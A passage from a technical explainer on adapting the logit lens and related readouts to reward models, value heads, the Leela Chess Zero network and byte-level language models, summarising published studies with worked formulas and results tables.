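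Explicit reward models do not do better on every kind of new data. Among models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat, explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues also rule out the idea that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. On a task about finding a closed route through every point of a graph, an implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any.

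An analyst may therefore interpret a readout from an implicit reward model as a preference for a meaning when it reflects a preference for particular words. Repeating the readout on paraphrases is a simple way to tell the two apart.

### Scoring every one-token answer

The reward lens returns one number per layer, so it doesn't give the ranked list of words that makes the logit lens easy to read. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, get such a list from the model's output. They ask "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer, which takes about 128,000 scores for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. The method needs no access to hidden states and works with any head.

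Christian and colleagues applied the method to ten open reward models and found differences that benchmark scores don't show. Two models from the same developer ranked "LOVE" and "freedom" near the top, but the first gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, while the second gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary terms for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in the second model. The researchers suggest that such terms appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers in the training data.

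Among the ten models, the variance of the scores was 5.7 for Skywork and below 0.001 for ArmoRM, so their raw reward differences are not comparable.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was significant in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". With a control for how positive each word is, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but for "worst" it grew stronger and was significant in eight. Frequent tokens can therefore be misleading here, as they are in vocabulary lenses. One-word answers are also unlike most of a reward model's training data, so the ranking may not carry over to full answers.

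Part of the ranking comes from the original language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the question. With positively worded questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The same difference appeared in the token probabilities of the underlying language models, before any reward training. It also persisted when the researchers trained new reward models from both families on identical data.

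They then treated the difference between the two language models as an implicit reward. The raw log-ratio gave extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

Here p is a token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. For the smallest pair of models described in detail, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes. The weighting makes the list readable, but the result is no longer the reward in the formula for implicit models, because a token that is unlikely under both models scores near zero even if one probability is many times the other.

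The exhaustive method could also give the reward lens a ranking of the whole vocabulary at each layer, which it lacks. Scoring a token already requires a full pass through the network, which produces a hidden state at every layer. Projecting those states onto w_r, with the norm included, would give each token a score at every layer and show where "freedom" overtakes "love". No such experiment seems to have been published. Like any other lens, it would need controls for frequent tokens and for coordinates that change between layers.

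## Value heads, and a chess network that outputs moves

A value head estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, whereas a reward model scores the finished answer. Developers add a value head to a language model for some kinds of reinforcement learning, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training then makes a token more likely if the answer turned out better than the value head had estimated, and less likely if worse. Game-playing networks also have value heads, alongside heads that output moves.

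### Two readouts of one language model

In its simplest form, the value head is linear and returns one number at every position t:

V_t = w_v · norm(h_{L,t}) + c

Here w_v is the value direction, and training fits V_t to the reward the model went on to receive. The lens replaces h_{L,t} with h_{ℓ,t}, as it does for a linear reward head. Unlike a reward model's reading, a single value reading is meaningful without a second answer for comparison. Fitting actual rewards fixes the absolute level of a value, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the absolute level of a reward undetermined. The value head also supplies a target at every token, which makes a trained readout much easier to fit.

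The value depends on how the model itself usually continues. A low value halfway through a correct proof may mean only that this model usually fails to finish such proofs.

If the value head and the token head share a trunk, both can be applied to the same state. The token readout gives the next token the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ, and the value readout gives the reward it would predict. In the first toy model, the residual stream is (1, 0) after layer 1 and (1, 2) after layer 2. With w_v = (1, −1), c = 0 and no norm, the value falls from 1 to −1 while the top token changes from A to B.

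It is tempting to conclude that B is a bad choice, but the value at this position is an average over everything the model might write next. If no reward arrives before the end and later rewards count in full, an accurate value head satisfies

V_t = Σ_v p(v) V_{t+1}(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and V_{t+1}(v) is the value after the model has written it. To find the value of B, one has to append B and read the next position. The equation also provides a check on the two heads' final outputs. Nothing in training makes intermediate readings satisfy it.

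If developers let the value loss update all the layers, it can push the trunk to represent expected reward. If they block those updates, the value head is only a linear probe on a trunk trained on other objectives, and accurate value estimates don't show that the token predictions depend on the value. One could test for this dependence by erasing the component along w_v at a middle layer and checking whether the token probabilities change.

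Other developers give the value head its own copy of the trunk. The two copies may start with identical weights, but training makes them diverge, so a reading from layer 20 of the value model describes only the value model. Its activations could reflect a mistake that the text-writing model's activations do not, or the reverse. As with a reward model, the original W_U may no longer give accurate token predictions on this copy.

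All of this follows from the form of the head, which cannot settle whether the middle layers use the coordinates that w_v reads.

### Heads with hidden layers and pooling

Many value heads are not linear. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, a Go program whose convolutional network keeps a vector for every point of the board. In the largest version, the value head reduces each point's 256 numbers to 48 and averages each of the 48 over the board. A hidden layer of 96 units processes the averages and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The final step produces nine outputs, including a predicted winning margin and logits for a win, a loss and no result.

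The averaging, called pooling, is linear. KataGo also passes on copies of each average multiplied by factors that depend on the board's width, but on a standard 19-by-19 board those factors are the constants 0.5 and 0.15. With pooling alone, the value would still have a fixed direction, and each of the 361 points would contribute 1/361 of the total. The ReLU removes the fixed direction because a hidden unit affects the output only when its input is positive, and which units are active depends on the board position. The trunk also ends with a ReLU.

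One can deal with this by running the whole head on the earlier states, as DecoderLens does with a decoder:

V_ℓ = ValueHead(h_ℓ at all positions)

All the positions must come from the same layer, or the pooled average mixes different depths. The drawback is that the result is a single number and can't be split into contributions.

The alternative is to linearise the head, which means replacing it with its slope at the final state:

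V_ℓ ≈ V_L + g · (h_ℓ − h_L)

Here g is the gradient of the value with respect to h_L. It gives a direction for this one input, and therefore an attribution for each layer, but it is accurate only for states close to h_L.

For example, suppose a head returns ReLU(x − y) and the final state is (3, 1), so the value is 2 and the gradient is (1, −1). At an earlier state of (1, 2), the head returns 0, but its linearisation around the final state returns −1, which the head can never produce. Using the gradient at the earlier state is no better, because it is zero there, which suggests that neither x nor y matters.

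To attribute a change in value to components, one can average the gradient along the straight line between the two states. In the example, the ReLU is active on two thirds of that line, so the average gradient is (2/3, −2/3). Its dot product with the change in state, (2, −1), is 2, exactly the true change in value. Applying the whole head is therefore the better choice for a layer-by-layer curve, and the averaged gradient for dividing a change among components. Linearising at the final state is best kept for small changes near the end of the network.

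KataGo has one output that can be read with something closer to an ordinary logit lens. This output predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, and every step between the trunk's last ReLU and the output's final tanh is linear. Ownership therefore corresponds to a single direction in the trunk's output, the same at every point. Applying that direction to earlier layers would produce an ownership map of the board at each depth.

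### How Leela Chess Zero scores moves

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapt the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, and test the adaptation in unusual detail. The engine combines a neural network with a search that tries out continuations. The network's move head suggests which moves to explore, and its value head evaluates the resulting positions. During training, the move head learns to predict how often the search visits each move, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues mostly study the network without the search.

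The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 95 million parameters. It uses the 64 squares of the board instead of tokens. Each square has a 768-dimensional vector and can attend to every other square.

The move head first passes each square's final vector through a small nonlinear layer. Two matrices then turn the result into a source vector, for a piece leaving the square, and a target vector, for a piece arriving there. The score of a move from square i to square j is the dot product of the two:

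score(i → j) = s_i · t_j

Separate branches handle pawn promotions. The head then discards illegal moves and applies a softmax to the rest.

Scoring a move requires the source vector of one square and the target vector of another, such as those of g1 and f3 when a knight moves from g1 to f3. Turning that score into a probability requires the scores of all the other legal moves. The lens therefore has to give the head all 64 squares from the same layer, whereas a language model's readout needs only one token position.

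Direct attribution is harder, however. Even without the nonlinear layer, if two network layers contribute s₁ and s₂ to the source vector and t₁ and t₂ to the target vector, the score is

(s₁ + s₂) · (t₁ + t₂) = s₁·t₁ + s₁·t₂ + s₂·t₁ + s₂·t₂

The two middle terms belong to both layers at once, so the score has no unique division between them.

### A logit lens for post-norm models

Leela is also a post-norm model, with its norms on the stream itself:

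h′_ℓ = LayerNorm( α h_{ℓ−1} + Attention(h_{ℓ−1}) )

h_ℓ = LayerNorm( α h′_ℓ + FeedForward(h′_ℓ) )

The constant α is about 2.34 and stabilises training. The ordinary lens fails here because a state from layer 5 has not been through the norms of layers 6 to 14, and the move head was trained on vectors that have.

Sandmann and colleagues zero every later sublayer, as the ordinary lens does in effect, but leave the later norms in place. With its sublayer output at zero, each remaining step is LayerNorm(α h). The norm divides by the vector's own standard deviation, so α cancels. What remains, once the norm's learned bias is also gone, is

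N(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / std(h)

where γ holds the learned gains and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The full lens applies two such steps for each later layer and then the unchanged move head:

PostNormLens(h_k) = MoveHead( N N … N(h_k) ), with 2(14 − k) steps

Each normalization step N has its own gains and computes its mean and standard deviation from the truncated state, not from the original run. At layer 14 no steps are left, so the lens returns the network's actual output.

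The lens has to keep the gains because they accumulate. If one entry of the vector has a gain of 1.1 in every norm and another has 0.9, the first grows about 275-fold relative to the second over the 28 norms that follow layer 0. The intact network multiplies everything that layer 0 wrote by all of those gains before it reaches the head, so a lens that omitted them would give the head a very different mixture.

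Removing the norms' learned biases is more debatable, since setting only the sublayers to zero would keep them. Sandmann and colleagues remove them because they appear as added constants when the final state is expanded into a sum, just like the biases of the attention and feed-forward sublayers, which the ablation deletes. The choice makes little difference, as keeping the norms' biases changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

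A tuned lens would be a poor choice for this study, because training it to match the final output would tend to hide any layers where the network favours a different move.

### Playing strength by layer

Unlike language, chess lets researchers test each layer's readout by having it play games. Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between the readouts from the input and from all 15 layers, with each readout playing its top move. They also ran the readouts as bots against other bots on the chess site Lichess.

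| Readout | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, barely changes until about layer 10, and then climbs steeply. This improvement with depth is good evidence that the readouts are not arbitrary, since there would be no reason to expect it from a lens with the wrong coordinates. The full network is still 598 Elo points stronger than the layer 13 readout, so by the standard Elo formula it should score about 97% against a version without its last layer.

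These readouts differ from many of GPT-2's, which are early approximations of the final answer. The entropy of the move probabilities stays roughly constant with depth, so they don't gradually concentrate on fewer moves. The rank correlation between each layer's ordering of the moves and the final ordering stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply.

One puzzle shows how much the ranking can change between layers. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3. The lens first ranks this move top at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. At layer 9, it gives 49% to a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it gives 52% to a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice ranks first again at layer 13, with 49%, and ends at 88%.

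### Correct moves that disappear

The knight sacrifice came back, but in other puzzles the correct move ranks first at some layer and the network ends up choosing a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept only those in which a weaker network gave the winning move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. To ensure that the full network could follow the winning line, they also required it to give each of the winner's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same difficulty filters.

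These numbers don't measure how often the network forgets solutions in ordinary chess, because the filters select difficult tactics. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the full network solved 88.6%, and the published percentages imply that it forgot the solution in roughly 450 of its failures. The same pattern appears in four other Leela networks.

In the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involves a sacrifice 87.3% of the time and ends in checkmate 45.6% of the time. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, and the network replaces them with a quiet move 68.3% of the time.

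The network's value head appears to know better. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. But this comparison involves running the network again on two new positions, each one move further on. On the puzzle itself, the value head does not register the win:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
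|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The two heads thus agree when they read the same position. Sandmann and colleagues check this with the chess version of the equation for V_t, which averages the values after each legal move, weighted by the move's probability. For forgotten puzzles, that average gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct reading of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which still has an average probability of 16.9%. The 97.0% therefore shows that looking one move ahead with the value head would usually reveal the mistake, but it is not evidence that the network had already evaluated the winning move correctly and ignored the result.

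The training objective does not seem to be the cause either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the move head would have learned to play that move if these positions had occurred in training.

### Found, or a by-product of skipping layers?

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network solves these puzzles internally and that a learned preference for safe play then overrides the solution. A sceptic could reply that the lens shows what the network would output without its later layers, and that this truncated network, which is never used to play, may pick the right move by accident.

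A puzzle counts as forgotten if any of the 15 readouts before the final one ranks the correct move first. If each readout guessed independently among 35 legal moves, at least one would pick the correct move by chance in about 35% of puzzles. Real readouts resemble one another, which lowers this figure, but the early ones also favour captures, which make up 77.9% of the forgotten solutions. Selection also affects the finding that the layer 13 readout is closer to the training search's target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. The set contains only positions on which the full network fails, so some earlier readout was bound to look good.

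Luck is a less plausible explanation in many cases because the correct move disappears so late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, it still ranks first after the last attention sublayer, when the lens skips only the final feed-forward sublayer. Luck is a much more plausible explanation for the other 36.6%, where the correct move ranks first only at an earlier stage.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, an earlier study of whether the same network looks ahead. They used about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solves, and they measured effects on its real output, so they did not need a lens. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then patched the vector of one square at a time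 from the changed position's run into the original run.

In the middle of the network, the most influential square was often the one where the winner's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the future square back to the square of the first move. A trained probe identified the future square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

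They note that this result concerns unusually tactical positions and a single line of play, and that it doesn't explain how the network computes the future moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to lines of up to seven moves (counting both players' moves) and reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines. The mechanism varies with the kind of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as happens after many sacrifices, and much less in other puzzles.

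Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern with somewhat weaker effects. For example, the probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. These results show that the network represents the winning line and that this representation supports whatever probability the correct move still has in the final output. On their own, they do not answer the sceptic, because the lens reading at an earlier layer could still have another cause.

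A further experiment connects the two, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the layer 13 readout ranked the correct move first. Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the one attention weight in L12H12 that links the future square to the first, then read layer 13 again. The correct move was no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles. That share was 9.8% when they instead zeroed the head's 4,095 other weights together, and 5.8% when they zeroed only the strongest of those. Zeroing a similar link in a second head along with the original one raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%.

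For those puzzles, the lens reading depends on a look-ahead mechanism that operates in the intact network, so it is not merely a by-product of skipping layers. The figures are lower bounds because the same information may travel by other routes. But more than half of even these favourable cases remain unexplained, and the figures don't apply to puzzles in which the correct move ranks first only at an early layer.

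### What steering adds

To test whether a preference for safety causes the override, Sandmann and colleagues needed a measure of safety. They used terms from the evaluation formula of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, such as the threats that the opponent poses. For each layer's readout, they calculated how much an average move would change each term:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · ( c(position after m) − c(position before m) )

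Here c is the term and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ's readout assigns to move m. The late layers shift towards moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats, and away from moves that create threats.

They then computed the average gradient of the final Δc with respect to the stream, using 10,000 positions from ordinary games. The same kind of averaged gradient would serve as a scalar readout for a reward. Adding a multiple of the gradient to every square steers the network towards or away from the concept. The best single setting, which reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which were used to choose the setting.

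On the broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same setting led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but it no longer solved 129 others. When the strength was chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions had much smaller effects.

Steering thus provides causal evidence that the network's failure on these puzzles depends on a direction connected with safe play, and that the correct move ranks high enough for a simple intervention to restore it to first place. It provides weaker evidence that the network had already found the move. In the broader set, steering recovered 62.4% of forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer's readout had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices and forcing moves far more often than ordinary positions do, so steering away from safe play should help on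 both groups.

The difference between 62.4% and 34.4% is consistent with hidden solutions in the forgotten puzzles, but it could also arise if the network came closer to choosing the correct move in those puzzles. Comparing puzzles where the correct move had the same final probability would separate the two explanations.

Another result fits the override account better. Steering at layer 2 can also recover forgotten puzzles, and Sandmann and colleagues tracked the correct move through the layers in 240 such cases. The intermediate readouts stayed close to those of the unsteered network, and about three quarters of the improvement in log-odds appeared in the final layer. Early steering therefore worked mainly by weakening the final layer's override of the correct move, not by helping the middle layers find it.

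The last layer still improves the network's play overall. Removing it lowers the network's rating by almost 600 Elo points, and on solved puzzles the layer makes the engine's search more efficient. It seems to apply a preference that is right in most positions and wrong in these. The lens alone could not have shown this, because a correct move that later disappears looks the same in the readouts as a lucky guess that later layers rightly discard. One way to estimate the share of lucky guesses would be to count how often the lens ranks a losing sacrifice first at some layer before the network rejects it.

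## Byte-level models

Unlike reward models, value heads and chess networks, a byte-level model still has a vocabulary, but it contains only the 256 possible byte values and usually a few special symbols. Computers store text as bytes, mostly in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, digit or space. A byte-level model reads these bytes directly and predicts the next one, so on English text the logit lens ranks single letters instead of word pieces.

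Many ordinary language models also use bytes, but only inside the tokenizer. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the 256 single bytes, 50,000 longer sequences built by merging sequences that often appear next to each other, and an end-of-text marker. GPT-2 can spell out an unusual string byte by byte, but on normal text it reads and predicts word pieces, and the lens shows these pieces. The difficulties below arise only when the model's output is a byte.

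Some byte-level models run every layer on every byte. Others group bytes into patches and run most of their layers once per patch. This saves a lot of computation, but those layers have no output vocabulary.

### Predicting one byte at a time

*EvaByte*, by Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, describes its 6.5-billion-parameter model as a flat stack. Like Google's ByT5, the model runs every layer on every byte. The lens formula needs no change for such models, but W_U has far fewer rows. For example, *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares decoder-only transformers that use a word-piece vocabulary of 128,256 items with ones that use a byte vocabulary of 260 items. ByT5 has an encoder and a decoder. The formula applies to the decoder, but the encoder requires DecoderLens.

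Suppose a byte model has just read a space, and the next word is "the" with probability 0.3, "to" with 0.2 and "a" with 0.5. The byte readout adds up all the words that start with the same letter:

P(t) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and P(a) = 0.5

In a byte-level model, the logit lens shows predictions for the next byte, so it can't distinguish "the" from "to" at their shared first letter. If one layer favours "the" and a later layer favours "to", the readout may not change. The most likely byte also may not be the first byte of the most likely word. If "a" has probability 0.45, "to" has 0.25 and other words beginning with t total 0.30, then t ranks first at 0.55, although "a" is still the most likely word.

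Recovering a word takes a product of conditional probabilities:

P("the") = P(t) · P(h | t) · P(e | th) · P(space | the) = 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.3

The last factor separates "the" from words such as "then". The state after the space gives only P(t). Getting P(h | t) requires appending the "t", running the model again and reading the new position. One more pass over the text plus a candidate word gives all the factors for that word, because each position predicts the next byte. Comparing 1,000 candidates takes up to 1,000 passes, though words with the same beginning can share some of the computation.

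If every factor comes from layer ℓ of a pre-norm model, the product is exactly the probability that the model would give the word if it skipped all layers after ℓ at every position. But the product no longer describes the state after the space, since each later factor comes from a position where the model has already read the correct letters. Those factors are often close to 1 for reasons unrelated to the context. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", where the "M" of "Mozart" is hard to predict and the remaining letters are comparatively easy.

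The end of any word can get a high score at a layer that has done little beyond spelling, because the earlier bytes narrow down the rest. Scoring the same word after an unrelated prompt gives a baseline for this effect. The effect also distorts averages. A curve of lens accuracy over all bytes mostly shows how early the model can complete words, so it helps to plot a separate curve for the first bytes of words.

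The small vocabulary also limits how much of the stream the lens can read. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and W_U has 256 rows, at least 3,840 dimensions have no effect on the logits except through the norm's scale. With 128,256 rows, every dimension can affect the logits directly. In ordinary models, vocabulary lenses sometimes reveal an intermediate concept such as "Mars". In a byte-level model, that concept could appear only as "M", which would not distinguish it from any other word that starts with "M".

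Gurnee and colleagues' template lens might suit byte-level models better, since it doesn't require an unembedding row for each word and can handle words that span several tokens, as nearly all words do in these models. It appears to be untested on them.

### Characters that take several bytes

Outside the Latin alphabet, a single byte is often not even a character.

| Character | Script | Bytes in UTF-8 (hexadecimal) |
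|---|---|---|
| t | Latin | 74 |
| п | Cyrillic | D0 BF |
| р | Cyrillic | D1 80 |
| ก | Thai | E0 B8 81 |
| 語 | Chinese | E8 AA 9E |

In Russian, the lower-case letters from а to п start with the byte D0, and those from р to я start with D1. At the start of a lower-case word, the lens therefore shows only which half of the alphabet the next letter comes from. Every Thai character starts with E0, and its second byte is either B8 or B9. Two of every three readings on Thai text are therefore almost constant, so a lens can predict most bytes correctly and still show almost nothing about the text.

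A "next byte" heat map is hard to compare across languages, because a byte can be a whole letter in one script and a third of a letter in another. It makes more sense to report one probability per character, multiplying the probabilities of its bytes as for words. This again requires appending bytes and running the model further.

### EvaByte's eight heads

EvaByte partly solves this problem by predicting the next eight bytes at once, with one output head per byte. Each head has 320 outputs, for the 256 byte values and 64 special tokens. To read an earlier layer, one applies all eight heads to h_ℓ.

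In the example, assume that a space follows "a". The heads for the next two bytes should then give these probabilities:

| Head | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Next byte | t 0.5, a 0.5 |
| Second byte | space 0.5, h 0.3, o 0.2 |

The second row now shows a shift from "the" to "to" between two layers. If a state clearly favours one word, the top predictions of successive heads could spell it out, for example as M, a, r, s.

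Like other heads that predict several tokens in parallel, EvaByte's heads give separate probabilities for each position and do not show which letters occur together. Multiplying these probabilities gives "ah" a probability of 0.15, the same as "th", although "ah" never occurs in the example. When EvaByte generates text, it combines the heads' predictions into candidate strings and checks several bytes in a single step. An analyst could similarly use the heads to pick a few candidate words, then compute the exact probability of each.

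Zheng and colleagues report that the later heads are often highly accurate. When they scored answers to multiple-choice questions with one head at a time, some later heads did better than the head for the next byte. The final states thus contain usable information about bytes further ahead. Training averages the losses of the eight heads, which directly rewards this, so a byte model with only one head may arrange its states differently. The results cover only the full network, and it is unknown whether the later heads produce readable text from middle layers.

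### Words rebuilt from single letters

A byte-level model's middle layers may represent whole words even though its outputs are bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this in BYTE-1B by asking it to copy short strings of English words. As it copied, the model repeatedly attended to the same positions in the original string. The paper interprets these as places where the model gathers information from neighbouring bytes. If so, the state at such a position may represent a whole word, but W_U has no row for that word.

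A study of ordinary language models shows what such a reading could look like. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models questions cut into single characters. These models normally read word pieces, and none had any extra training for the new format. To see whether the models reassembled the words, the researchers decoded the hidden state at every character with the input embedding matrix W_E instead of the unembedding:

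p = softmax( W_E h_ℓ )

They chose W_E to identify the words in the input rather than the words the model was about to predict. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output, the formula is the logit lens without the final norm. At each layer, they collected the five top-ranked tokens from every position. The recovery score is the share of the question's usual tokens that appear in this collection.

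The table gives the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with the recovery score from each model's best layer.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Accuracy with single characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

The highest scores on four question sets ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%. Some models did worse on longer words. Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens but 39% of those with five or more characters, while Gemma's rates were 83% and 82%.

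The score is lenient because a 100-character question produces up to 500 guesses. Counting a token only when it appears at one of its own characters lowered the scores slightly but did not change the pattern across layers and models. Another baseline would be how often the tokens of an unrelated question appear in the same lists.

The highest score is also a poor predictor of how well a model handles single characters. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen lost 2.3. Yang and colleagues found that, within a model family, models with stronger recovery in the early layers lost less accuracy. This didn't hold across families. Mistral-7B had a recovery curve broadly similar to Qwen's but lost 58.4 points.

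To test whether the models use the recovered words, the researchers removed each token's direction from the states at its characters, starting at a chosen layer and continuing to the end:

h ← h − (h · w_t) w_t

Here w_t is the token's row in the output matrix. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers, where the words first become readable, but barely fell when it started in the late layers. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing them still greatly reduced accuracy. This fits the idea that the model rebuilds words early and then uses them.

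Two details of the test leave some doubt about the size of the effect. The formula removes a direction exactly only if w_t has length 1. If its length were 2, the formula would turn a component of 1 into −3, which is a much stronger intervention than removal. The test also removes output directions, whereas the recovery score uses input directions, and in Qwen2.5-7B these come from different matrices. Removing random directions in the same way would show how much of the loss is general damage.

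In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues stopped the characters of each token from attending to one another in the first five layers, and recovery scores fell in all three models. In one example, masking only the letters of "France" in "What is the capital of France?" lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with a capital but had lost most of the information about which country was meant. As written, the mask also prevents each letter from attending to itself, so blocking the exchange between letters may not account for the whole drop.

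The decoding method works because W_E contains a row for "France", learned from many occurrences of the word as a single token. A byte model's embedding matrix has rows for individual bytes, such as "F", "r" and "a". The model may well build a state that represents France, but its embedding matrix has no row for the whole word with which to decode that state. Yang and colleagues did not study byte-level tokenization, and a model that never received words as single tokens may not rebuild them in the same way.

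### How the Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) explicitly groups bytes. It does most of its computation on vectors that each represent several bytes. It processes a text in four steps.

1. A separate byte model with about 100 million parameters estimates how uncertain the next byte is, measured by the entropy of its prediction. A new patch starts wherever this entropy exceeds a threshold. In an alternative version, a new patch starts where the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next.
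2. A small local encoder gives every byte a vector and combines the vectors of each patch into a single patch vector, using attention restricted to the bytes of that patch.
3. A large global transformer processes the sequence of patch vectors. This is where most of the layers are.
4. A small local decoder converts the results back into bytes. At each of its layers, the byte states attend to the output of the global transformer and then to one another. An output matrix finally turns each byte state into 256 scores.

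A patch can be a single letter or span several words. In Pagnoni and colleagues' illustration, the name "George R.R. Martin" splits into two patches, "G" and the rest, because everything after "Ge" is easy to predict. The average patch length depends on the threshold, and the paper tests averages of about 4.5, 6 and 8 bytes.

The global transformer has its own residual stream, with one vector g_ℓ per patch after each layer ℓ. These vectors have no unembedding, and constructing one would be hard. BLT has no fixed list of patches, so the matrix would need a row for every possible patch. Four-byte patches alone would require 256⁴ rows, or about 4.3 billion.

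The decoder's 256-row output matrix doesn't work on the global vectors either. They are typically longer than the byte vectors, so the multiplication fails. Even if the sizes matched, the matrix would be the wrong one, because it was trained on byte states that had already passed through the decoder.

*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni et al., 2026) specifies that the last byte of a patch attends to that patch's own global vector, while the other bytes attend to the previous patch's vector. Each byte position predicts the next byte, so a patch's global vector contributes to the prediction of every byte in the next patch. A readout from a global vector should therefore target the whole next patch.

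### Decoding an earlier global state

The most direct readout skips the later global layers and runs the local decoder as usual:

GlobalLens(ℓ) = LocalDecoder( g_ℓ for all patches, byte states )

If the global transformer normalises its output, g_ℓ should go through that norm first. Decoding g_ℓ from the last global layer gives BLT's actual prediction. Decoding it from an earlier layer gives what BLT would predict if the remaining global sublayers added nothing, which is the counterpart of the ordinary logit lens. All patches need states from the same layer, because if one replaces only the newest patch vector, the decoder can still get information from later layers through the preceding bytes.

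This readout can produce words, which the lens on a flat byte model can't do from a single state. The global vector stays the same while the decoder writes the next patch, so one can score "Mars" letter by letter by rerunning only the small local modules:

P_ℓ(Mars) = P(M | g_ℓ) · P(a | M, g_ℓ) · P(r | Ma, g_ℓ) · P(s | Mar, g_ℓ)

Each factor also depends on the preceding bytes. If the word would normally extend over several patches, the decoder can keep generating bytes from the same global vector. Kallini and colleagues use BLT's decoder this way to speed up generation. It drafts several bytes past the usual patch boundary, and the full model then checks them.

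The main source of error is the decoder's direct access to the text. Pagnoni and colleagues describe the decoder as starting from the local encoder's final byte states, which already reflect nearby text. Kallini and colleagues describe it as starting from plain byte embeddings, so it is worth checking the code of the model in question. The decoder also attends to earlier bytes. After "Mar", it could probably predict "s" or "k" without input from the global transformer.

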